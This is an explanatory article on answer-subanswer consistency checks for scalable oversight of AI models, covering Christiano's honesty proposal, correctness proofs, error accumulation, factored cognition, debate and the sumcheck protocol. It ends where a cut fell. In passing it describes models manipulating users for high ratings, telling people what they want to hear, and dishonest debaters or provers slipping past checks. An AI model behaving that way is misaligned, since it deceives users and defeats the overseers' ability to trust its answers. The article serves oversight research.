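# Consistency checks between answers and subanswers as a training signal

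## What is a consistency check between an answer and its subanswers?

A consistency check between an answer and its subanswers is a test for systems that answer questions, such as language models. A supervisor splits a hard question into easier ones, has the model answer them all, and compares its answer to the hard question with what the other answers imply. Because the comparison needs no answer key, it could provide a training signal for scalable oversight, the family of methods for supervising a model on questions that its supervisors cannot answer unaided.

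### Training without correct answers

To train a model on a task, developers need a way to score its performance. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, because the rules determine who won. For many other tasks, people have to supply the signal by labelling images, steering a robot by remote control or judging a model's behaviour. Neither method works for tasks the paper calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't perform such a task, or take in enough of it to judge someone else's performance.

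Developers can sometimes wait for the outcome, since economic growth over several years is some evidence about a policy, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. Developers therefore tend to use a short-term proxy. For example, they might use users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, but a model that pursues it aggressively may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

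On tasks like these, the supervisor has no correct labels for training, but may still know how a question breaks into parts and how the answers to those parts combine. A consistency check uses this knowledge to test whether an answer agrees with its subanswers.

### The parts of the check

Imagine a supervisor who can add two numbers but loses track with four. The supervisor asks a model for 17 + 25 + 8 + 30, and the model answers 80. This is the top-level answer, meaning the answer to the original question. The supervisor can't judge it directly, so they split the question into two subquestions, 17 + 25 and 8 + 30, and ask the model each one separately. The model's answers, 42 and 38, are its subanswers. Both subquestions are leaf questions because the supervisor doesn't split them any further. Somebody may be able to check the answer to a leaf question directly, in this case by counting.

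The supervisor also needs a combination rule, which determines the answer that follows from a set of subanswers. Here the rule is addition, and 42 + 38 gives 80. The top-level answer matches, so it passes the consistency check. If the top-level answer had been 90, the check would have failed, and the supervisor would have learned that at least one of the model's three answers was wrong, but not which one.

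In general terms, let A be the model's answer to a question Q, let A₁, …, Aₖ be its answers to the subquestions Q₁, …, Qₖ, and let f be the combination rule. The answer passes when

A = f(A₁, …, Aₖ).

This condition doesn't include the true answer to Q. Everything in the equation except f comes from the model. Passing the check therefore shows that the model's answers are consistent with each other. To conclude that the top-level answer is correct, we must also assume that the subanswers are correct.

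The comparison is informative only if the model reaches A without applying f to its own subanswers. A model that got 80 by adding 42 and 38 would pass automatically, even if 42 and 38 were wrong.

The supervisor determines which questions are leaves by choosing how far to split them. A supervisor who found 17 + 25 too hard could split it into 10 + 20 and 7 + 5. The model's subanswers would then be 30 and 12, the same rule would give 42, and 17 + 25 would have its own check instead of being a leaf. Repeated splitting turns a single question into a tree, with a check at each question that was split.

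Outside arithmetic, few questions have a rule as strict as addition for checking an answer against its subanswers. Suppose a supervisor who reads no French wants to know the tone of the sentence *C'est la fin*. The supervisor can ask the model what the words mean and confirm in a dictionary that *c'est* means "it is" and *la fin* means "the end". If the model then says that the writer sounds sad, that fits the literal meaning well enough. But "relieved" would also fit if the sentence closed an account of a long and tedious job, and "angry" would fit if it came after a quarrel. The literal meaning would still rule out an answer such as "the writer is politely asking for directions".

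Here the combination rule leaves a range of acceptable answers, some more plausible than others, and a person has to judge whether a given answer falls within it. In the notation above, f returns a set of answers, and the check only tests whether A belongs to that set. Passing is weaker evidence that A is correct when the set is larger. Even a supervisor with a perfect dictionary can be wrong about the tone, whereas trusting 42 and 38 is enough to settle their sum.

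### Christiano's proposal

The problem of French tone comes from Paul Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The post asks whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check its answers will also answer honestly where they cannot. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines an honest model as one that generates text that is truthful to the best of its own knowledge, so an honest model can still be mistaken.

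Christiano considers a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that has learned to predict sentences in both English and French without seeing a large collection of translations. To predict how an angry French letter continues, the model must make some use of the fact that the letter is angry. Christiano therefore thinks the model has learned a good deal about French. It is an open question whether its answers to questions asked in English will reflect what it has learned.

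He divides the knowledge into three categories. Supervisors can check answers about grammar against a textbook and answers about the literal meaning of words against a dictionary. He stipulates that they have no means of assessing tone beyond looking at those literal meanings. Developers then fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, on the two categories they can check, and see what it does with the third. Christiano credits a talk by the machine-learning researcher John Schulman for the thought that a model may generalise more readily when it has only to fill in a missing cell of a grid:

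| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks behaviour that training selects for, and the question mark stands for behaviour the developers hope to get without selecting for it.

The first version of the grid lacks the middle row, and Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail in that form. He thought it was much more likely to succeed if answers also had to be plausible. People who cannot tell whether an answer about tone is correct can often tell whether it is the right kind of answer. For example, if somebody asks whether the author is angry or sad, a reply that *en colère* means "angry" doesn't address the question, while a reply that the word *fin* suggests sadness more than anger does, even if it is wrong. Human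 raters can penalise the first kind of reply without knowing any French, and training on their ratings pushes the model towards the second.

This leaves models that tell the truth about tone and models that have learned to make up convincing answers. Christiano's hope rests on the other two columns, where training has already forced the model to tell the truth about grammar and definitions. Telling the truth everywhere may therefore be the easiest policy for it to learn. To rule out more models, he suggests "more elaborate consistency checks" and describes two. One compares the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence and penalises the answer if the two seem too far apart. The other has the model describe the same linguistic construction in several contexts and checks whether the descriptions are consistent. Only the first has the structure of an answer and its subanswers, with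 the literal meanings as the subanswers and a judgement of plausibility as the combination rule.

The experiment works because it only simulates supervisors who can't judge tone. Many people speak both languages, so they can supply answers about only grammar and definitions during training, then grade the model's answers about tone. Since tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano prefers to compare two models on the same category, one that received supervision in that category and one that did not. He also suggests training the model on German and Spanish and testing it on French, or training it on sentences at school reading levels and testing it on college-level ones.

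The number of columns is deliberately small because Christiano thinks the real problem also has few, even though machine-learning systems usually generalise better from a thousand varied categories than from three. People can get some questions right quickly, some with careful thought, some only after a very thorough analysis, and some not at all. Each step is a jump to a new kind of question, and a developer has only a few earlier jumps to learn from.

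He was concerned about what he calls the instrumental policy, under which a model tells people what they want to hear. He expected this to become a severe problem eventually, but not in systems like GPT-3, where he expected more mundane failures first. The experiment was meant to show how far those mundane failures go and how well a mixture of known answers and coherence conditions can reduce them.

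Christiano's post is a proposal and reports no results. He says that he knows of nobody planning the work and invites others to take it up. He put the chance of a strong positive result on the translation task at perhaps 50 per cent, and warned that even a success might mislead. Honest answers to questions about French sentences, unlike convincing nonsense, resemble text from the model's original training, so the model might answer honestly for a reason that would not apply to questions no human can answer. He thought that a model that plays Go or StarCraft and has read nothing about the game would make a cleaner test.

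### From coherence to subanswers

The post uses the terms plausibility, coherence and consistency. The wording about answers and subanswers comes from an exchange in the comments between Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, available on LessWrong under *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*. Uesato was much more pessimistic than Christiano about honesty carrying over to unfamiliar questions, but more optimistic about scalable oversight. They agreed that the proposed experiments mainly address whether honesty carries over. The coherence conditions are harder to assign to either problem, and Christiano explained them by comparing them to amplification.

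Amplification is a training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018 for tasks beyond human scale. A person splits a question into subquestions, the current model answers them, and the person uses the subanswers to choose a final answer. The model then learns to produce that final answer by itself, so it can better help the person with the next, harder question.

Amplification produces the answer from the subanswers, whereas a consistency check takes an existing answer and existing subanswers and tests whether they agree. Christiano argued that the two methods give much the same assurance when the subanswers fully determine the answer, though he allowed that training on the check might change the subanswers as well as the answer. He said that imposing a coherence condition on material nobody can supervise is quite similar to feeding whatever does generalise into amplification.

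Christiano gave Uesato a second reason for wanting such conditions. A model may have learned a lot about the tone of French sentences without connecting it to the English word "tone", because it has never seen an example of the kind of answer people expect. Requiring its statements about tone to be consistent with one another and with everything else it says limits what the word can mean. A consistency check would then teach the model what the question means as well as catch bad answers. This is a conjecture, and the exchange offers no experiment to support it. Christiano did not think existing work had tested the idea, and said nobody had tried asking several questions about one text and checking whether the answers agreed.

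### Agreement among repeated answers

This kind of consistency check is easy to confuse with majority voting, which is simpler and also needs no answer key. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so a developer can ask it the same question twenty times and take the most frequent answer. Majority voting compares only these answers to a single question, without using subquestions or a rule for combining their answers.

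Checking an answer against its subanswers can catch a mistake that the model makes every time, which comparing repeated samples would miss. Suppose a model handles short sums well but drops the carry in long ones. On 17 + 25 + 8 + 30, the units add up to 20, but the model fails to carry the 2 and answers 60. Twenty samples all give 60. The subanswers are still 42 and 38, which add up to 80, so the consistency check fails and reveals the error. Conversely, a model might answer 80 in some samples and 90 in others, which shows the developer that it is unsure, while the subanswers add up to 80.

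Splitting the question also produces easier subquestions, which may eventually become easy enough for a person to check. Repeated sampling doesn't offer this, because every reply answers the same hard question and is equally far beyond what the supervisor can check.

Researchers also compare a model's answers to the same question under different conditions. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, part of which uses scenarios from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The researchers first ask for a fact in a neutral setting, then put the model under pressure and look for a contradiction. A model that says a sum is 80 when asked plainly, but 90 when a user insists on 90, would fail. The contradiction is evidence that the reply under pressure departs from what the model otherwise treats as true, so the test concerns honesty.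 It doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that believes the sum is 90 will give 90 both times and pass.

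## When does passing the check prove the answer correct?

If each set of subanswers determines exactly one answer, then the model's answer is correct whenever it passes the check and the model's subanswers are correct. Christiano considered this case in the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*.

### One split

The proof takes one line. Let T be the true answer to a question Q, and let T₁, …, Tₖ be the true answers to its subquestions. A correct combination rule f gives the true answer when the supervisor applies it to the true subanswers, so T = f(T₁, …, Tₖ). Now suppose that the model's answer A passes the check, and that each of its subanswers Aᵢ equals Tᵢ. Then

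A = f(A₁, …, Aₖ) = f(T₁, …, Tₖ) = T.

If the rule is correct and a wrong answer passes the check, at least one subanswer is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to analyze debate, a method of scalable oversight in which one AI system defends an answer and another looks for flaws in it. In the paper's version, a debater loses at once if its answer doesn't follow from its own subanswers. A debater with a wrong answer must therefore give at least one false subanswer, so there is always an error for its opponent to find.

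The sum 17 + 25 + 8 + 30, with subquestions 17 + 25 and 8 + 30, shows how many wrong combinations of answers the check rules out. Suppose we keep only the last two digits of each number, so that every answer is one of the 100 values from 00 to 99. The model can give 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations of a top-level answer and two subanswers. Each of the 10,000 possible pairs of subanswers agrees with exactly one top-level answer, so 10,000 combinations pass. Only one of these has all three answers correct, with a top-level answer of 80 and subanswers of 42 and 38.

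The check has ruled out 99 per cent of the combinations but hasn't narrowed down the sum, because each of the 100 possible top-level answers still appears in 100 of the combinations that pass. If the supervisor now counts and confirms that 17 + 25 is 42, 100 combinations remain, one for each value of the other subanswer, and they still include every possible top-level answer. If the supervisor also confirms that 8 + 30 is 38, only one combination remains, and its top-level answer is 80.

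### From one split to a tree

The argument extends to a tree by induction from the leaves up. Each leaf question has height 0, and every other question has a height one greater than that of its tallest subquestion. Suppose the leaf answers and combination rules are all correct and every check passes. If all the answers up to height h are correct, then any answer at height h + 1 has passed a check against correct subanswers, so it is correct too. The top-level answer is therefore correct.

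For example, a supervisor who splits 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 and 7 + 5 can confirm the leaf answers 30, 12 and 38. The check on 17 + 25 then establishes 42 without anyone verifying it directly, and the check on the whole sum establishes that 42 + 38 = 80.

*Eureka* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific discovery, proves a similar theorem for tasks that the system repeatedly divides into subtasks. If verifiers accept every leaf (a subtask that isn't divided further) and every step that merges results, the final result is correct. But a leaf may be correct even if no verifier can certify it, and the whole task may then remain unresolved.

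### What the proof assumes

The leaf answers have to be correct, so someone has to check them or have some other reason to trust them.

The combination rule also has to be correct. Suppose a car travels 60 km at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h. A supervisor who averages the two speeds will expect 45 km/h, but the car covers 120 km in three hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h. A model that makes the same mistake will pass the check with two correct subanswers and a wrong answer.

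A correct rule for combining subanswers can still give a wrong answer if it is misapplied, which is a particular risk when the model does the combining. *Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer to a compound question with the answer it reaches in stages. For example, a researcher might ask the model where the author of *Hamlet* was born, then separately ask who wrote *Hamlet*, insert the name into "Where was … born?" and ask that. The model could name the author correctly and still get the birthplace wrong, so the proof applies only if the model also answers the last question correctly.

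The subquestions must also settle the original question, and each subanswer must mean the same thing to whoever uses it as to whoever produced it. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, make these conditions explicit for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their system, DecoVal, takes a query written by a language model and divides it into blocks. A person or another model judges each block against its subquestion, assuming that the inputs from other blocks are as described. They prove that the whole query is correct if every block is correct in this sense, provided that the blocks recombine into exactly the original query, each input's description matches what the earlier block was supposed to compute, and the last block's task is to answer the original question.

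In one of their examples, a query must find the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where "small" means less than 20 per cent of the average quantity for the same part. A query that used the average over all parts would look plausible when read as a whole. The error is easier to see when a separate block computes the threshold, because that block should return the threshold for a given part but doesn't take a part as input.

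Finally, the splitting has to end without becoming circular. Suppose the kitchen and hall clocks show the same time. A supervisor splits the question of whether the kitchen clock is right into whether the hall clock is right, then splits that back into the first question. Both splitting rules are correct because the clocks agree. But every check passes whether both answers are "yes" or both are "no". Circular splitting and endless chains of new subquestions both fail because they give the induction no leaves to start from. In the discussion of his post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski was concerned that a dishonest debater could exploit "flawless but non-well-founded argument trees".

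### How leaf errors accumulate

A supervisor rarely knows that every leaf is correct, and even a small error rate per leaf can make at least one error likely in a large tree. If each question has two subquestions, a tree with ten levels of splitting has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Suppose each leaf answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. All of them are then right with probability 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 64 per cent. With an error rate of 0.001 per cent per leaf, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. In general, N independent steps with error rate ε are all correct with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, 2026).

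Errors are often not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models reasoning step by step made errors on 3.1 per cent of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9 per cent of steps that followed an error. For a given average error rate, such clustering leaves more trees with no errors. If all 1,024 leaf answers were always right or wrong together, the chance of any error would be only 0.1 per cent.

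A supervisor who doesn't know how the leaves' errors depend on each other can still limit the chance that at least one leaf is wrong, because that chance can't exceed the sum of their error rates. With 1,024 leaves and an error rate of 0.001 per cent per leaf, the limit is 1.024 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per leaf, the sum is 102.4 per cent, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent anyway.

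Voting at each leaf can reduce the error rate. If three samples are independent and each is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, a majority of them is wrong about 0.0003 per cent of the time, and the chance of an error anywhere among the 1,024 leaves drops to about 0.3 per cent. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) voted on every step and completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake, although one step took 18 rounds.

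That puzzle has no especially hard steps, so the result may not carry over to tasks that do. *LEAD* (2026) studies another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the error rate on most steps was close to zero. But on larger versions, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got certain steps wrong more than half the time. They repeated the same mistakes, so more votes didn't help. A supervisor with a tree of questions therefore learns more from the error rate on the hardest leaves than from the average error rate.

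Splitting a question further makes each judgement easier but requires more of them. Suppose a person judges a whole query correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the query is split into four blocks, and they judge each block correctly 97 per cent of the time with independent mistakes, they would judge all four correctly 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, of the time. At 90 per cent per block, they would judge all four correctly only about 66 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues use the same multiplication to choose how finely to divide a query for a particular person or model.

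They also tested whether dividing queries helps in practice. Twenty students who knew SQL each judged one whole query and one that DecoVal had divided. The students caught 36 per cent of the errors in whole queries and 91 per cent in divided ones, without rejecting any correct query. When language models were the judges, on 305 questions, division raised the share of errors caught by 7.0 to 16.9 percentage points. The student sample is small, but the large difference suggests that making each judgement easier can more than make up for having more judgements to make.

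### When a leaf error does no harm

The 64 per cent figure is the chance that at least one leaf is wrong, which can be higher than the chance that the top-level answer is wrong. *FoE* (2026), a study of errors in models' reasoning, makes this distinction by counting an answer as wrong only if at least one "decision-critical" error influences it.

In a tree of sums, a single wrong leaf always changes the total. With 1,024 leaves and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of exactly one wrong leaf is about 37 per cent, so a total calculated from those leaves is wrong at least that often. Two errors can cancel, as when a model gives 43 and 37 instead of 42 and 38. If the question is only whether the total exceeds 50, replacing 42 with 45 doesn't change the answer.

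Li and colleagues give an example with a majority vote. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If a model reports that 66 papers meet this condition, at least 17 of those reports must be false to overturn the majority. If it reports only 50, one false report is enough. One false report would also be enough under a rule that required all 99 papers to meet the condition. The majority rule can therefore tolerate many errors or none, depending on the subanswers, and random checks of large trees work much better when it can tolerate many.

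### When the subanswers leave the answer open

Uesato accepted Christiano's argument but thought it would rarely apply, because it needs a deterministic rule that people know, which he called "a very strong condition". He expected that a supervisor would more often have some subanswers that don't determine the right answer, and that nobody would have asked countless other subquestions. He didn't pursue the point, and Christiano didn't reply to it.

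The objection is about how often the proof applies, not whether it is valid, and it depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient checks. A check is necessary if a correct answer always passes when the subanswers are correct, so failing it shows that the answer or a subanswer is wrong. A check is sufficient if only a correct answer can pass when the subanswers are correct, so passing it completes the proof. If the check is written as a rule that returns a set of acceptable answers, the set for a necessary check includes the correct answer, T, and the set for a sufficient check contains nothing except T.

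Adding 42 and 38 exactly gives a check that is both necessary and sufficient. Comparing only the last digit gives one that is necessary but not sufficient, since ten of the 100 possible answers end in 0 and would pass. A check can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose someone claims that a pharmacy in town is open, and the supervisor accepts the claim only if the pharmacy on the High Street is open. The claim is true if that pharmacy is open, but it may also be true when that pharmacy is closed, because another one may be open.

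*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* compares the tone a model reports with the literal meaning of the text. Passing this check doesn't prove the answer correct, because several tones can fit the same words. A correct answer can also fail. For example, if a writer sarcastically praises a terrible dinner, a supervisor with only a dictionary may penalise the model for correctly describing the tone as contemptuous.

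Several necessary checks can sometimes be sufficient together. If the supervisor knows that the sum of 42 and 38 lies between 0 and 99, checking that the last digit is 0 leaves ten candidates. The remainder after division by 9 gives another check. 42 leaves 6 and 38 leaves 2, so the sum must leave 8. Eleven numbers below 100 do so, but only 80 also ends in 0.

Christiano hoped that something similar would happen with language. In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he argued that each more stringent plausibility check eliminates more bad ways of answering, until perhaps only a set of isolated possibilities remains, though he thought this was too optimistic if taken literally. Uesato replied that a model could be completely honest, coherent but often inaccurate, or anything in between, and still satisfy the training. One can count the remaining candidates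 in arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable way to count the policies that survive a set of checks on French tone, so the supervisor can't tell when the checks are sufficient.

Another response is to look for a split that proves the original claim when all its parts are true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) has a language model divide a claim into subclaims that are meant to be "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". If a coding agent has to fix a bug, the claim that it succeeded might be divided into the subclaims that the reported bug is gone and that there are no new defects. The subclaims are together equivalent to the original claim only if the model chooses them correctly. If the task also required the program to stay fast, both subclaims could be true even though the agent had failed.

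Li and colleagues deal with this by letting their combination rule reject a split. The rule may accept a split only if a person can easily verify that it settles the question, even if this means rejecting some valid splits that are hard to verify. This preserves the proof but leaves some questions unanswered.

### From proof to probability

Most checks provide evidence rather than proof, and the law of total probability shows what that evidence depends on. Among answers that pass, let s be the probability that all the subanswers are correct. Let r be the probability that the answer is correct when they are, and w the probability that it is correct when at least one of them is wrong. Then

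P(answer correct | check passed) = s × r + (1 − s) × w.

With a correct deterministic rule, r is 1, so the probability that the answer is correct is at least s. For instance, if s is 0.95 and w is 0.1, the probability is 0.955. If the subanswers instead leave several answers open and r is only 0.6, the probability falls to 0.575, and even complete certainty about the subanswers would raise it only to 0.6. Asking another subquestion that narrows down the answer would then help more than rechecking the existing subanswers.

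Passing the check is itself evidence that the subanswers are right, so s can differ from the model's usual accuracy on the subquestions. In the two-digit sum, if the model gets both subanswers right 90 per cent of the time and, independently, the top-level answer right 70 per cent of the time, then all three answers are right, and the top-level answer passes, in 63 per cent of cases. If the answers agree by luck in about one in 100 of the 10 per cent of cases with a wrong subanswer, another 0.1 per cent of all cases pass, and s is 0.63/0.631, or about 99.8 per cent.

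The check is less informative if the model's mistakes are related. Suppose the top-level answer agrees with the wrong subanswers half the time. These cases then make up 5 per cent of the total, and s falls to 0.63/0.68, or about 93 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how often false answers agree with false subanswers.

### Which questions have suitable trees?

The proof is useful on hard questions only if those questions have trees that meet its conditions. The hypothesis that they do is called factored cognition. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated a strong and a weak version of it in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

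According to strong factored cognition, a person can answer any question correctly, either directly or by splitting it into subquestions and combining the subanswers. Weak factored cognition requires only that every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions and subanswers in which a person can verify the answer at each leaf, and can verify every other answer by assuming its subanswers are correct. Shah added that the person must never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct. This condition makes passing the check sufficient to prove the answer correct.

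The difference is whether the person has to find the tree or only verify it. If the question is whether 8,051 is prime, someone who sees the subquestion "What is 83 × 97?" can multiply the numbers, get 8,051 and conclude that it isn't. Coming up with that subquestion is harder. Shah noted that a person might find a tree by searching through the possibilities, in which case the weak version would imply the strong one, but only if the search is feasible. For 8,051, dividing by each prime in turn finds 83 on the 23rd attempt. For the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, the same search would never finish in practice, though a computer could still easily check the multiplication.

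Amplification relies on the strong version of factored cognition, because a person does the splitting and the combining. Debate can rely on the weak version if the debaters are capable enough to find the tree of subquestions themselves. Which version a consistency check needs depends on who writes the subquestions. A supervisor who writes them needs something close to the strong version, while one who only verifies the model's proposed split can rely on the weak version.

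Demski doubted that even the weak version could hold for every question. He compared it to claiming that all problems are in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. Since some problems are not in PSPACE, he suspected that Shah was defining "correct answer" rather than making a claim about all questions.

Formal work on debate makes a narrower claim. Li and colleagues consider only problems that have a finite tree and an agreed combination rule. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise defines correct answers recursively from the leaves upwards, and looks at problems where an AI system can correctly answer every question in the tree. Treating factored cognition as a property of particular kinds of question is more defensible than assuming it for all of them, but somebody then has to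 establish it case by case. The rules of addition guarantee suitable trees for arithmetic, but questions about French tone may have no suitable tree for a supervisor who has only a dictionary and a grammar book.

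## Can a few spot checks certify a tree too large to read?

Even when a question has a suitable tree, the tree may have far more leaves than anyone can read. Ten levels of two-way splits give 1,024 leaves, and thirty levels give more than a billion. The supervisor would like to check a few leaves and conclude that the top-level answer is correct.

### One flaw among a thousand leaves

Suppose a lawyer has to decide whether every clause in a 1,024-clause contract is sound. The lawyer splits the contract into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single clauses. A model answers "yes" to every question in the resulting tree, but one clause has a fatal flaw. All the consistency checks pass, because each "yes" about a larger part follows from the "yes" answers about its two halves.

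If the lawyer starts at the top and picks one half at random at each level, they reach the flawed clause with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If they read 100 random clauses instead, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to read 973 clauses, which is nearly the whole contract.

Choosing the clauses more cleverly hardly helps. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of judgements a supervisor needs when the only way to learn about a leaf is to have someone judge it. For this contract, a lawyer who wants to be right 95 per cent of the time, both when the contract has a flaw and when it doesn't, needs at least 922 judgements, even if they can question the model as much as they like.

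The clauses are separate facts, so checking the others won't reveal a flaw in one. If the leaves instead come from a known formula, a supervisor can ask questions where almost any answer would expose the error.

### The sumcheck protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol for checking large sums. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier who can do much less computation. The protocol turns a claim about the sum of 2ᴺ values into a claim about a single value at a random point (*Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*, 2026).

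Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + xy + y, with arithmetic modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Each variable can be 0 or 1, which gives four leaves: g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 1, g(1, 0) = 2 and g(1, 1) = 4. The prover claims the leaves add up to 7. A verifier could easily add four numbers, but the same steps work with thirty variables and a billion leaves.

The prover first adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable X. This gives 2X + (3X + 1) = 5X + 1, which the prover sends to the verifier. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for X and gets 1 and 6, which add to 7 as claimed. So far this is an ordinary consistency check, with 1 and 6 as the subanswers for the two halves of the tree.

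The verifier now picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 10, rather than looking into one of those halves as an ordinary spot check would. It calculates 5 × 10 + 1 = 51. The prover must then defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 51, even though the original question didn't involve x = 10.

The prover replies with g(10, Y) = 20 + 11Y. Substituting 0 and 1 gives 20 and 31, which add up to 51, so this check passes too. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and substitutes it to get 20 + 77 = 97. It then computes g(10, 7) directly from the formula as 20 + 70 + 7 = 97. The values match, so the verifier accepts the original claim.

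*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) points out that the verifier evaluates the formula only in this last step. The verifier has accepted the sum of four leaves without looking at any of them.

### Why a false total rarely survives

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 8. If it sent 5X + 1, the check would fail at once, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 6X + 1, whose values are 1 and 7.

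Two different lines meet at no more than one point, and this remains true modulo a prime such as 101. The correct line, 5X + 1, and the false line, 6X + 1, agree only at X = 0. When the verifier picks X = 10, the false line gives 61 instead of 51, so the prover must defend another false claim. The prover might send 20 + 21Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 61. This line agrees with the correct one, 20 + 11Y, only at Y = 0. If the verifier picks Y = 7, the prover's line gives 167, which is 66 modulo 101, but the verifier calculates that g(10, 7) is 97 and rejects the claim.

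The prover escapes detection only if one of the two random numbers falls where the false line meets the true one. Each number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of doing so, so the total chance is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. The verifier must also accept only straight lines, because a curve could meet the true line at more points.

With n variables, each appearing to at most the power k, the chance is at most nk/p, where p is the prime. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves a slightly looser bound that uses the total degree in place of k. The total degree is 2 here because of the term xy, so that bound would be about 4 per cent. For thirty variables, each to the power 1, and the prime 2,147,483,647, the bound 30/p is about one in 70 million.

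The same lie is easier to catch when the verifier can check values of X other than 0 and 1. The prover's polynomial, 6X + 1, gives the correct total for x = 0 and a wrong one for x = 1, so a verifier who inspected one of those halves at random would miss the error half the time. The polynomial is correct at only one of the 101 possible values of X, so a verifier who picked one of them at random would miss the error with probability 1/101.

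The protocol also makes the prover commit to an answer before the verifier reveals the challenge. Otherwise, a prover who knew that the verifier would pick 10 could cheat by sending 90X + 60. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, and its value at 10 is 51, which is correct.

### Testing a program without knowing what it should compute

The sumcheck verifier knows the formula for g. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for a supervisor who has only a program and wants to know whether it computes a linear function. Modulo 101, a linear function multiplies every input by the same number. The supervisor picks random inputs x and y, runs the program P three times, and checks whether

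P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y).

This is a consistency check in which x + y is the question and x and y are the subquestions, although the subquestions are no easier than the question. A program that computes a linear function always passes. If a program fails the check on a fraction δ < 2/9 of all pairs, it agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of the inputs.

Passing many random trials is therefore good evidence that a program is close to linear, but the program may still be wrong on a few inputs. For example, a program that doubles every input except 40, for which it returns 0, fails on 298 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or about 3 per cent. A supervisor who tries 20 random pairs has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

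The supervisor can work around such exceptions. To find the value at 40, they pick a random r and calculate P(40 + r) − P(r). This gives the correct value, 80, for 99 of the 101 choices of r, even though P(40) itself is wrong.

However, a program that triples its input passes as reliably as one that doubles it. There are 101 linear functions modulo 101, one for each multiplier, and agreement between the program's answers can't distinguish the one the developer wanted from the others. The developer needs outside information, such as the fact that an input of 1 should give 2. One trusted value is enough because linearity fixes the rest. For a class of functions with more free parameters, the developer would need more trusted values.

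### Questions that no formula describes

Sumcheck works on problems that don't start out as sums if someone can rewrite them as polynomials. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024) gives the usual translation for logic. The condition "x or not y or z" becomes 1 − (1 − x)y(1 − z), which equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. The verifier can then substitute 10 for x, even though the original condition allowed only "true" or "false".

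Nobody knows how to do this for most questions in ordinary language. A supervisor can ask whether a French sentence sounds angry or sad, and might write 0 for angry and 1 for sad, but no tone corresponds to 10. The supervisor also couldn't carry out the last step of the protocol, because they have no formula for calculating the correct answer.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the obstacle more generally. Classical interactive proofs need a mathematical description of the whole computation, whereas human judgement is a black box that a verifier can consult but not inspect. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. As with the contract, the result of such a computation may depend on every answer from the box being correct.

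Chen and colleagues construct protocols for two kinds of exception. In one, the black box is a polynomial of low degree, and the verifier needs to consult it only once. The other, more plausible for human judgement, is a robust computation, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If at least 1 per cent of the answers must be wrong to change the result, then 300 random checks of a computation with a changed result will miss every error at most about 5 per cent of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million.

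They suggest making a task robust by rewording each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Like voting at each leaf, this wouldn't help with a mistake that everyone makes.

### Letting an opponent choose the branch

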